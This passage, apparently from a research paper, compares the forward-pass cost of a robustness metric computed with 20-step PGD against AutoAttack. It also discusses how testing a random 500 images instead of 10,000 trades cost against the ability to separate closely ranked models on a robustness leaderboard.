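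On the most robust of these models, R with 20-step PGD needs less than a hundredth of AutoAttack's passes. But the same PGD run also gives accuracy under PGD, so R needs no fewer passes than that simpler measure. Testing fewer images also reduces the number of passes. At 6,691 passes per image, AutoAttack needs about 67 million passes for 10,000 test images and 3.3 million for a random 500. The smaller test is precise enough to separate a model with 40% robust accuracy from one with 55%, but not two models ranked next to each other near the top of the leaderboard.
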